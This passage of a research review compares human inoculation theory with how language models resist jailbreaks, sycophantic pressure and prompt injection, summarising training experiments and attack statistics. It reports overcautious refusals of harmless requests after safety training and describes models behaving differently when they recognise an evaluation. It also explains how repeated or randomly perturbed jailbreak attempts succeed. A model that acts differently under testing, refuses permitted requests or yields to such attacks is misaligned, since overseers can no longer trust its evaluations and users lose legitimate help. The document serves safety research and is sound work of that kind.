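### Confidence in a refusal

Most of this evidence concerns factual answers, and even the judgements about hate speech and answer quality differ from refusing a dangerous request. Jeripity Venkata notes that nobody knows whether the results on contradicting documents extend to refusals. Stated confidence is also harder to interpret for refusals, because a model might be sure that a request is harmful but unsure whether to refuse it, for instance when the user claims to be a doctor.

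Confidence is easier to define as a probability, because researchers can estimate how likely a model is to refuse a request by repeating it many times. Kapoor and colleagues' results suggest that this probability may not predict resistance to jailbreaks, since their Qwen models looked safer than their Mistral model only until someone attacked them. But those results compare different models. To test whether certainty predicts resistance, researchers would need to check whether the requests a single model refuses most reliably are also the ones it keeps refusing under attack. A jailbreak that disguises a request may also stop the model from recognising it, in which case confidence about refusing the plain version would offer no protection.

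## Practising against attack in advance

Training a language model on attacks paired with good answers is the nearest equivalent of McGuire's inoculation. The main questions are whether this practice protects against unfamiliar attacks, and whether it improves the model's judgement or only makes it more suspicious. Refutation is also part of McGuire's theory, so a model that learns what is wrong with the attacks should gain more than one that only learns to answer them correctly.

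### Training a model to ignore pressure

Models often answer a plain question well but answer badly when the user adds something irrelevant, such as their own guess. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* uses the good answer to correct the bad one. It pairs a clean prompt, which is a plain question or harmful request, with a wrapped prompt, which adds pressure to the same text, such as a stated preference for a wrong answer or a role-play around the request.

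Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) trains what the model writes. The model first answers the clean prompt. For jailbreaks, the researchers keep only pairs in which it refused the clean prompt and complied with the wrapped one. They then fine-tune the model to answer the wrapped prompt as it answered the clean one. Nobody has to write example answers, and the examples always match the model's current abilities and rules.

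Activation consistency training (ACT) works inside the network. The researchers record the original model's activations on the clean prompt, then train the model to produce similar ones on the wrapped prompt:

loss = average of ‖h(wrapped) − h₀(clean)‖²

Here *h* is the activations of the model in training, *h₀* is the original model's activations, and the average covers every layer and every token in the final stretch of text that the two prompts share. The method doesn't train directly on the model's answers. An earlier experiment suggested that this approach could work. When the researchers copied clean activations into Gemma 2 2B as it read a wrapped question, the model avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49%.

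The researchers compared both methods with preference training, which pushes the model towards its clean answer and also away from the answer it gave under pressure. The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning off. ClearHarm and WildguardTest contain harmful requests with jailbreaks. XSTest and WildJailbreak contain harmless requests that look harmful, and WildJailbreak's are also written like jailbreaks.

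| Training | Avoids user's wrong answer | Attack success, ClearHarm | Attack success, WildguardTest | Harmless answered, XSTest | Harmless answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0% | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| ACT | 86.7% | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| BCT | 89.2% | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Preference training | 73.0% | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |

BCT stopped most jailbreaks, but the model also refused about a quarter of the harmless requests written like jailbreaks. Preference training stopped about as many attacks, but it led the model to refuse even more of those harmless requests. It also made Gemini more sycophantic, although it reduced sycophancy more than any other method in the smallest model tested. ACT reduced helpfulness less overall but gave much less protection.

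Gemini had little sycophancy to remove. Gemma 3 27B had more, and both consistency methods raised the share of questions on which it avoided the user's wrong answer from 68% to about 80%. Neither method changed any model's accuracy on a general knowledge test by more than about 2.5 points.

Some of the lost helpfulness was avoidable. Other BCT settings gave weaker protection but reduced helpfulness less. The researchers also left out the harmless borderline examples that developers usually add to safety training, which they expect would fix the problem, though they did not test this. The method depends on the model behaving well on the clean prompt, since otherwise it would train the model to be consistently unsafe.

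### Attacks missing from the training data

The jailbreak tests mixed attack types the models had trained on with new ones, and the results aren't reported separately, so they can't show how much of the protection extends to new attacks. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* reports that BCT tends to make models memorise the surface forms of their training examples.

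Its alternative has the model write its own answers to wrapped prompts throughout training. A frozen copy of the original model is given only the clean prompt and scores each token of the answer by how likely the copy would have been to produce it. Training then moves the model towards answers that score well. The model therefore practises on the mistakes it currently makes, whereas BCT trains it to copy a fixed set of good answers. Across three models, the rate of adopting a user's wrong answer fell from 15.4% to 11.2% with BCT and to 8.1% with the new method. BCT also lowered one model's score on a maths test by 28 points, and the new method largely avoided such losses.

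The hardest test used a second language model as the attacker. It was trained with reinforcement learning to write jailbreaks against each defended model in turn, for harmful requests that the defended model had not trained on. The new method blocked nearly 99% of them. The figure for BCT is unclear, because 87% is the share blocked in the paper's abstract but the share that got through in its introduction. The attacker was a small model with a limited number of training rounds, and its jailbreaks may have resembled those used to train the defended models. Even so, an attacker that adapts to the defence is a much better test of resistance to new attacks than a fixed list of jailbreaks.

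Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief*, tested transfer in another way, drawing directly on McGuire's research. They gave models simulated tools for making payments, submitting web forms, sending messages and changing calendars. The models then received genuine and false notices asking them to act. The researchers trained two small models on 249 invented false notices, each paired with a refusal, and 249 genuine ones, each paired with the right action. They trained a comparison group only on genuine notices. The tests used 204 real attacks from fact-checking archives and scam text messages.

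| Model | Training | Acted on real attacks | Completed genuine requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 77.5% | 97.5% |
| | Genuine notices only | 97.2% | 99.5% |
| | Genuine and false notices | 27.3% | 96.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 86.8% | 97.5% |
| | Genuine notices only | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| | Genuine and false notices | 15.5% | 83.9% |

Practice on invented attacks clearly carried over to real ones. It also made the models better at telling attacks from genuine notices. With a hit defined as declining to act on an attack, d′ was 2.4 in Llama and 2.0 in Gemma, compared with 1.2 and 0.8 without training. Training on genuine notices alone made both models act on almost anything.

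In these tests, the models had to rate each notice's credibility before acting. Without that step, the trained Llama acted on 71% of attacks and the trained Gemma on 44%. Llama's result varied so much between its three training runs that its improvement over the comparison group was no longer reliable. The tools were the same in training and testing, so the experiment doesn't show whether the protection would extend to new kinds of action.

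### Resistance without stubbornness

A model that practises only on misleading arguments may learn to reject every argument. To measure this, Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, built a test called DuET-PD, which uses 2,246 multiple-choice questions on professional knowledge or safety. After the model answers, the user argues over three rounds for a wrong answer if the model was right, or for the right answer if it was wrong.

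The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B on half of the questions. GPT-4o-mini wrote ideal replies, which refuted the misleading arguments and accepted the correct ones, and preference training taught Llama to favour these over its own replies. They trained one version only to resist misleading arguments, and another to accept correct ones as well. The table shows how often each version accepted each kind of argument on the other half of the questions. The d′ column, calculated here from those rates, counts an accepted correction as a hit and an accepted falsehood as a false alarm.

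| Questions | Training | Accepted a valid correction | Accepted a falsehood | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | None | 98.7% | 96.7% | 0.4 |
| | Resisting only | 14.4% | 6.6% | 0.4 |
| | Resisting and accepting | 89.4% | 73.5% | 0.6 |
| Safety | None | 71.7% | 94.2% | −1.0 |
| | Resisting only | 1.2% | 0.7% | 0.2 |
| | Resisting and accepting | 70.3% | 14.0% | 1.6 |

On the knowledge questions, training the model only to resist sharply reduced its flip rate but made it no better at telling falsehoods from corrections, because it had stopped changing its answers in response to either. Balanced training worked very well on the safety questions, where the model rejected most falsehoods and still accepted most corrections, but it helped only slightly on the knowledge questions.

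The difference probably reflects the model's prior knowledge. Llama initially answered only 37% of the knowledge questions correctly, compared with 72% of the safety questions, and practice can't help a model judge a correction if it has learned nothing about the answer. Yang and colleagues' puzzles showed the same dependence on knowledge. The d′ values are rough because the valid and misleading arguments concerned different questions. The training and test arguments used the same seven persuasion techniques, so the experiment provides little evidence about unfamiliar kinds of argument.

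Huang and colleagues added a training experiment to their study of stated beliefs. They trained each model on 400 cases in which it had abandoned a correct answer, teaching it to keep the answer and name the rhetorical tactic used against it. They also tried a system prompt that told models without this training to keep correct answers when faced with persuasive arguments. The table shows the share of answers the models kept under persuasion.

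| Model | No defence | Instruction only | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 35.7% | 72.1% | 79.3% |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 33.1% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 39.2% | 41.8% | 41.4% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 13.1% | 39.2% | 13.7% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 9.1% | 24.5% | 11.5% |

The benefit ranged from almost complete protection to almost none. The training method may explain part of this, because GPT-4o-mini was trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service and the others were trained with a technique that adjusts only a small number of added weights. But Mistral improved by 44 points with that technique, so the training method can't be the whole explanation.

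The training did little damage to GPT-4o-mini's knowledge, since the model still answered 94% of questions correctly before any persuasion. But its 98.6% is also less impressive than it looks, because Huang and colleagues did not test whether it would accept a valid correction. The version of Llama trained only to resist kept over 99% of its correct answers on safety questions, but it also rejected nearly every correction.

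### Better judgement or more suspicion

Applying the same formulas to refusals gives mixed results for consistency training. On WildguardTest and WildJailbreak, BCT barely changed Gemini's discrimination (d′ went from 2.1 to 2.0) but moved c from 1.0 to −0.4, a large shift towards refusing. With ClearHarm instead of WildguardTest, Gemini's d′ rose from 1.6 to 2.5. In the four Gemma models, d′ rose by 0.2 to 0.6 even on the less favourable comparison. BCT therefore seems to improve discrimination in most cases, but also to make models more likely to refuse. WildJailbreak supplied only 105 harmless requests, so small differences could be due to chance.

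Warnings are more reliable at making models suspicious than at improving their judgement. Kanaan and colleagues gave five untrained models a short advance warning about misinformation, then tested them on 196 false notices and their genuine counterparts. Compared with an unrelated message of similar length, the warning significantly reduced harmful actions in four models. Gemini 3.6 Flash's harmful actions fell from 29% to 7%, but the share of genuine requests it completed also fell, from 89% to 48%. Its d′, a measure of how well it distinguished false notices from genuine ones, fell from 1.8 to 1.4, and Llama's fell from 1.1 to 0.7.

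The warning improved the models' ratings of which notices were credible, but their actions followed those ratings poorly. Before any warning, the five models acted on 27% to 99% of the false notices they had rated untrustworthy. Many of the notices were also about changes of schedule or place that a model couldn't check, and a model can protect itself against those only by acting less often in general.

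In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) gave people and models the same briefing, so the two can be compared directly. The briefing described 13 groups of persuasion strategies common in false claims, such as borrowed authority and appeals to fear. One version added a reminder that persuasive language does not prove a claim false. The people and models then rated how believable true and false claims were on a seven-point scale.

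Without a briefing, Gemini 2.5 Flash rated true claims 0.88 points higher than false ones when it reported having no reliable knowledge of them. Learning the strategies alone halved that gap to 0.44, because the model rated true claims lower. Adding the reminder widened the gap to 1.96. GPT-4o-mini improved with or without the reminder. Among 749 American adults, neither version reduced belief in true claims. The full briefing didn't significantly improve people's judgement overall, but it widened the gap by 0.42 points on claims they found unfamiliar.

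The models' gains may be inflated, because GPT-4o wrote all the false claims while the true ones came from news outlets and official sources, so a model could have told them apart by style. Still, Gemini's result shows that a model can respond to lessons about manipulation by distrusting anything persuasive, as critics of human inoculation feared people would.

In people, that dispute is still open. The 33 experiments in Simchon and colleagues' favourable analysis far outnumber the eight studies in the critical 2023 reanalysis, but all 33 came from the research group that promotes inoculation, as Stafford points out in *Helping people spot misinformation*. If those experiments share a flaw, such as using false news that is unrealistically easy to recognise, adding more of them does not remove it. An independent 2024 study that collected its own data found only an increase in scepticism.

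Feedback on genuine examples may help both people and models. When researchers added exercises with feedback to two inoculation games, players became better at telling true news from false, mainly because they recognised more of the real news. The training that most clearly improved models' ability to tell attacks from legitimate input also included genuine requests or valid corrections alongside the attacks.

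### Whether refutation adds anything

With BCT, models can learn to resist attacks without training on refutations. The model writes its training answer to a clean prompt, which doesn't contain the attack, so the answer doesn't refute it. The model learns to respond as if the attack were absent, and this stops most jailbreaks.

Kanaan and colleagues tested refutation more directly by comparing the short warning with two "prebunks", which combined a warning with misleading examples and their refutations. Neither prebunk was better than the warning alone at preventing harmful actions in any of the five models, and on Llama both were significantly worse. One prebunk was a poor test because its examples came from a collection that may not have contained false claims: an audit of 150 items found none that were verifiably false. The other used examples in the same format as the attacks and still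 did no better than the warning.

Huang and colleagues' training also taught models to identify what was wrong with an argument. It beat simply telling models to hold firm by only 4 to 7 points in three models and did worse in the other three. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of teaching models to identify flaws, because the training changed the weights and the instruction changed only the prompt.

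The best evidence that content matters comes from Guo and colleagues. For GPT-4o-mini, a general prompt to think about accuracy had no effect, and the reminder about persuasion raised the gap between true and false claims only from 0.77 to 1.00. A briefing on the strategies raised it to 1.61, and the reminder and briefing together raised it to 2.06. But the briefing explained general techniques without refuting particular claims, and the model judged claims without anyone trying to change its answers.

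None of these experiments isolates the effect of refutation in training. Tan, Chin and colleagues used ideal replies that refuted each misleading argument, but they had no group that saw the same arguments and simply repeated the correct answer. Adding that group, and a third whose replies replaced the refutations with filler of the same length, would test McGuire's claim. All three groups would also need practice in accepting valid corrections, and the test should use persuasion techniques that none of them had seen.

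### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting has a similar name but addresses a different problem, which is that models often learn something unwanted along with something useful from the same training data. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) train the model on examples with a system prompt that instructs it to show the unwanted trait, then remove that prompt when training ends. The model learns the useful behaviour and shows much less of the unwanted one.

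In their simplest experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 to answer maths problems in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. Normally the model carried both habits over to unrelated conversations. When the training examples included the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, but still often in capitals.

The proposed explanation follows from the loss that fine-tuning reduces:

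loss = −log P(training answer, given the prompt)

Suppose a model would normally write in Spanish 1% of the time. When it is trained on Spanish responses, the choice of language initially contributes a loss of about 4.6. If the prompt raises the probability of Spanish to 95%, that loss is only about 0.05, so changing the model's general habits would reduce it very little. These numbers are invented, but the experiments fit the idea. Prompts worked only if they described or implied the unwanted trait, and a placebo with very similar wording did not work.

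The method can also limit the side effects of harmful training. Training a model to write insecure code can make it misbehave in unrelated conversations. When the system prompt during training described the model as malicious and evil, this wider misbehaviour almost disappeared, although the model still wrote insecure code.

Consistency training and inoculation prompting both train a model on prompts that push it towards bad behaviour. Consistency training pairs those prompts with good answers, so the model learns not to give way. Inoculation prompting pairs them with the bad answers they ask for, so the model gets no practice in resisting an attack, and it has no existing disposition to defend.

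Tan, Woodruff and colleagues found that various system prompts could bring back the unwanted trait, including one that merely described the model as writing code. A model trained this way behaves better by default but can easily be prompted to misbehave, whereas psychological inoculation is supposed to make people harder to persuade.

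## Where the comparison with people holds and where it fails

Models learn from human writing, in which people defer to experts, return favours and stick to positions they have already taken. Post-training then often rewards answers that human raters find polite and cooperative. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) say they think models pick up human responses to social influence from both sources. In 126,000 conversations with three models, they found that using familiar persuasion principles raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%.

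The result shows that models respond to some of the cues that influence people, but not whether they do so for the same reasons. A person who follows a crowd may think the crowd knows better or may be afraid of standing out. A model might switch to the crowd's answer simply because that answer is in the text it is reading.

### Conformity without a speaker

In a typical conformity experiment, researchers tell a model that other people or models chose a wrong answer and count how often it switches. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, point out that such a message both mentions others and shows the model a particular wrong answer. To separate the two effects, they kept the wrong answer and removed the mention of others.

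They gave six open models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, multiple-choice questions from seven datasets and recorded the probability of each option. They then inserted six lines of text and asked again. In the main conditions, every line gave the wrong answer to which the model had given the highest probability. Some versions attributed the lines to people, and one had no attribution. The models always chose their most probable answer, so chance could not explain a change. The table shows how often the models changed a correct answer.

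| Text before the second answer | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| An option that did not exist | 15.2% |
| A wrong answer with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same answer from numbered people | 57.4% |
| From named peers in conversation | 66.8% |
| From a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |
| From a retrieved reference | 80.4% |
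| From a corrupted log file | 67.7% |

Overall, the models abandoned 57% of their correct answers when the text mentioned numbered people, and more when it mentioned nobody. A researcher who tested only the first condition might have called the result conformity. Mentioning people lowered the rate in four models and raised it in the other two, so the direction of a speaker's effect depends on the model.

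In a side experiment with two of the models and two of the datasets, a single line stating a wrong answer with no speaker overturned 91.6% of correct answers, compared with 51.3% when the line came from one named person. Repetition can't explain the 91.6%, because the line appeared only once. With six lines, the figures were 74.7% with no speaker and 62.7% with six different speakers. The 66.5% in the main experiment is a better general estimate, since it covers all the models and datasets.

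Hu and Qu suggest that models treat the inserted answer as evidence. The two models abandoned 52% of their correct answers when the lines were attributed to an unrelated random string, compared with 85% to 99% when the source was a person, a database, an expert or a reference. Social psychologists distinguish informational influence, where people take others' answers as evidence, from normative influence, where people go along to be accepted. On this reading, apparent conformity in models is mostly informational.

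When the six unattributed lines gave the *right* answer, models that had already chosen it still abandoned it 25.7% of the time. A model weighing evidence should have kept its answer, so some of the changes probably occurred because almost any extra text makes these small models' answers less stable.

A model might also treat an unattributed line in a chat as the user's own view, in which case the line would still have a speaker. Hu and Qu reply that a log file worked about as well, but a user could have supplied that too. People also tend to believe a claim more after hearing it repeatedly, so an effect that needs no speaker may still have a human counterpart. Still, the experiment shows that following a majority is weak evidence of yielding to social pressure. Li and colleagues, for example, labeled some failures in their eight-challenge test "social conformity", but they would need a version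 without the people to know whether the label is right.

The study also counts against the certainty prediction. It measured confidence as a probability before the challenge, as a proper test requires, and found that it barely predicted which answers would flip. The median AUC was 0.62, with a range from below chance to about 0.9 across combinations of model and dataset. Even when a model gave its first answer a probability above 99%, the unattributed lines overturned it more than half the time.

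After a flip, the models gave their new wrong answer an average probability of 0.92, so a developer who saw only the final answer would have had little reason to doubt it. Asking the models to explain the change didn't help much either. In 95% of flips without a speaker, they justified the new answer by discussing the question itself, and in another 2.9% they cited other people, though nobody had mentioned any.

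### Repeated attempts

Someone who has just turned away a con artist will probably be warier if the same person calls again. A model normally starts each conversation exactly as it started the last, so an attacker can try again as if nothing had happened. If every attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

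If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 63% over 100 attempts and 95% over 300. Keeping the total risk below 5% over 1,000 attempts requires a chance per attempt of about 0.005%, or one in 20,000.

Repeated attempts are a serious problem for the certainty prediction. The obvious measure of a model's certainty about refusing is how reliably it refuses, but even a model that refuses 99% of the time has almost no protection against someone who can try 300 times. Psychologists usually attack an attitude only once or a few times, so their experiments provide little evidence about the difference between 99% and 99.995%.

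The formula overstates the risk when attempts are correlated, which happens when some requests are much easier to break than others. Suppose half of all requests have a 2% chance of success per attempt and the other half never succeed. The average is still 1%, but 100 attempts at each request would break only 43% of them, and no number of attempts would break more than half.

Tests of prompt injection show this effect in real models. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email. The table compares the formula with results reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, Schneier's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), and Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1. The tests differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the models.

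| Model | Success per attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted by the formula | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding tasks | 2.7% | 200 | 99.6% | 67.5% |

The last row means that the attacker succeeded at least once in 27 of 40 scenarios. In the same test, the attacker succeeded on 9.3% of attempts against Claude Fable 5.1, more than three times the rate against Opus 5, but in only four more scenarios. Two models can therefore differ widely in the attacker's success rate per attempt even when a persistent attacker would succeed in nearly the same number of scenarios.

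Correlation between attempts slows the growth of risk but doesn't stop it. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains why. For any one task, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. Averaged over many tasks of different difficulty, that chance can shrink much more slowly, as a power law, because the hardest tasks are likely to remain unsolved even after many attempts.

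Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, apply the same idea to jailbreaks. They assume that each request has its own chance of success and that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. For a large number of attempts *N*, this gives:

share of requests not yet broken ≈ C × N^(−α)

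Here *C* and α are constants estimated from the data, and a smaller α means more requests have a chance close to zero. If α is 0.4, for instance, ten times as many attempts reduce the unbroken share to about 40% of what it was.

This method used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method, which assumed that each request's observed success rate was its true rate, was off by 12 points. It assumes that a request that failed 100 times will never succeed, though it may succeed with more attempts.

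Attempts can also be correlated because they all use the same kind of attack. After 6,000 attempts on one system failed, Willison (2026) warned that this gave no guarantee against someone with a more sophisticated approach. Even if those attempts had been independent, their failure would rule out only success rates above about 0.05%, at 95% confidence, which is ten times the rate needed in the example of 1,000 attempts.

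New attacks can change a model's measured attack success rate. On one prompt injection benchmark, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time in the July results that Schneier quotes and 4.8% of the time in Anthropic's September results. The September results covered nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, though the testing conditions had changed in other ways too. An attacker who learns from each refusal could also do better than the formula predicts, because the chance of success would rise with each attempt.

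Outside a test, the attacker has some disadvantages. Anthropic notes that real attackers usually don't know the details of the system, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. A company can keep records and block an account even if its model has no memory of earlier attempts. When Anthropic added probes to detect injected instructions, the number of coding scenarios in which attacks on Opus 5 succeeded fell from 27 to 11. These defences protect the product but don't strengthen the model's disposition.

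### Attacks without an argument

Feng and colleagues tested an attack that makes only random surface changes to the text of a request. It gives the model no reason to comply, yet within 1,000 attempts it drew harmful answers from GPT-4.1-mini on 89% or 93% of requests, depending on the judge. It succeeded less often than a more elaborate attack on a single attempt, but more often by the fifteenth.

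Attacks like this weaken the elaboration prediction most. Careful thought prepares a person to answer a persuader's reasons, but these attacks contain no reasons. McGuire's account of inoculation has a similar problem because it relies partly on refutation, and there is no claim here to refute.

Reasoning can still help if it lets a model work out what a disguised request means, as o1 did with an encoded message. This is closer to reading comprehension than to resisting persuasion. Practice can also help, since consistency training reduced jailbreaks without having the model refute anything. The inoculation prediction could therefore hold for these attacks even if McGuire's explanation doesn't apply to them.

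### What lasts after a conversation

One way people can become more certain is by resisting a strong attack. Resisting an attack in one conversation doesn't make a model more certain in the next, because conversations don't change its weights. This weakens the comparison with inoculation, in which people carry the experience of one attack into the next.

Attackers do learn from experience. Anthropic reports that models targeted in public attack competitions usually do worse on a benchmark built from those competitions, because participants often tailored their attacks to the models they were attacking. Anthropic therefore excludes those models from its comparison.

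Fixed weights also have advantages. A model's training doesn't fade over a few weeks as human inoculation often does, although further training can weaken it. Developers can also collect attacks and train the next version on them, so a model can benefit from attacks on its predecessors more directly than a person can.

People who believe they have withstood a strong argument tend to resist later ones better. A similar effect might occur in a model within a single conversation, because its earlier replies remain in its context. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues found that models became more confident in an answer they had already chosen. To test for the effect, researchers could give a model a conversation in which it has just rejected an argument, describe that argument as strong in one version and weak in another, and then present a new challenge. If models resemble people here, they should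 resist the new challenge better when the earlier argument was described as strong.

### Support from other people

How strongly people hold an attitude also depends partly on whether the people around them share it. Eaton and colleagues describe experiments in which participants discussed campus issues, such as unannounced searches of student rooms, in online groups. The researchers controlled what the other members appeared to think, so that some participants met only agreement and others met a range of opinions. When participants later read a message against their own view, those from the mixed groups changed their minds more. Surveys of people's real social networks show the same pattern.

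Agreement from others might make an attitude harder to change by suggesting that it is correct, by making a change of mind socially awkward, and by sparing people the mixed feelings that come from disagreeing with friends. A model has no friends, and the only groups it encounters in a conversation are those described in the text, so an attacker can describe whatever group suits the attack.

This difference weakens the embeddedness prediction most. Several things make an attitude important to people, but only its connection to their values has an obvious counterpart in a trained model. Tying a behaviour to values may therefore reproduce only part of what makes important attitudes last.

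Models may not treat values as people do. In *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) simulated social networks of language models. They told each model its previous answer to a yes-or-no question and the percentage of its peers that had answered the opposite, then asked for its final answer. Gemini 1.5 Flash switched only when more than 70% of its peers disagreed, while GPT-4o-mini switched even when a minority disagreed.

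Psychologists generally regard values as more stable than attitudes, and Mehdizadeh and Hilbert expected the same of models. Instead, which of the two was more stable depended on the direction of the pressure. Models that had supposedly said yes to a core value resisted changing that answer, but models that had supposedly said no switched to yes easily. Attitudes showed the reverse pattern.

The models may simply have been inclined to say yes to questions such as whether they value green energy, whatever the prompt said about their earlier answer. If so, the results on values show the models' default answers but little about how deeply any value was embedded. Both models are also several generations old.

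### Whose attitude a test measures

A persuasion experiment depends on the assumption that the same person holds the attitude before and after the message. This assumption may not hold for a model, because it can present many personas, and a change of persona can greatly alter how often an attack succeeds. If a model complies with a harmful request while playing a role, the attack may have overcome the model's disposition to refuse, or it may have brought out a character that never had that disposition.

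Some requests in the Wharton experiments gave the model a role to play. The persuasive and plain versions used the same role, so comparing them is still fair. But the results for those requests may reflect how the model expects that character to respond to persuasion, which could differ from how it responds as an assistant.

Embeddedness faces a further difficulty because a refusal tied to the assistant's character may not survive when an attacker replaces that character. People also behave differently at work and at home, but they keep the same memory and live with the consequences of what they do in both places. Even Millière's argument that people resist manipulation by weighing conflicting norms assumes that a single person holds those norms.

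Researchers can partly deal with this by testing the same disposition under many personas and reporting how much the results vary. A refusal that holds under all of them is a stronger result than one that holds only for the default assistant. It would also suggest that the refusal doesn't depend on the assistant character, which would count against the idea that embedding it in that character makes it strong.

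### Inspecting and rerunning a model

Models are easier to experiment on than people. Hu and Qu could ask the same model the same question with and without a speaker and read the probability of every option each time. Psychologists can't make participants forget one version before showing them another, so they usually have to compare different groups. This difference makes all four predictions easier to test without weakening any of them, and it gives the certainty prediction a measure that psychologists don't have.

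A model may still behave differently when it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, discusses Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with access to the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored whether awareness of being tested had shaped a choice. The judge found that it had in 43% of transcripts, up from 32% for Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

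People also try to guess what an experiment is about, so psychologists face a similar problem. It matters most for honeypot evaluations, which supply much of the evidence on teaching models reasons. If one kind of training makes a model better at recognising staged scenarios, the model could score well without having a stronger disposition. Researchers can read the model's internal activity for signs that this might be happening, but they also need to measure how the model behaves when it is unaware that a scenario is staged.

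Attackers can rerun models too. Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can try attacks for as long as they like without the developer noticing.

### Using an imperfect analogy

The comparison can still be useful despite all these differences, because even an inaccurate analogy can suggest a good experiment. Meincke and colleagues say that nobody knows exactly why persuasion works on models, but they argue that social psychologists' long experience of studying influence makes their methods valuable for studying AI.

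Work on inoculation supports this view. Kanaan and colleagues drew on McGuire's theory to test both practice and refutation on models, and only practice helped.

Some of the four explanations could also hold for models while others don't, since the sources of attitude strength are largely separate even in people. Practice could protect models even though social ties can't, and if the certainty prediction failed, that would be only weak evidence about embeddedness.

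The analogy is less useful for deciding which attacks to test. Psychology is a good source of tests involving arguments, majority pressure and authority, but it wouldn't lead a researcher to try random surface changes or repeat the same request a thousand times, so a developer who tested only against persuasion would miss both.

The comparison with people can also make a familiar explanation seem better supported than it is. Hu and Qu's models appeared to conform until the researchers ran a control without the crowd. Other experiments inspired by psychology need an equivalent control. If the effect is just as large in the control, the human explanation is probably wrong, even when the models behave as people do.
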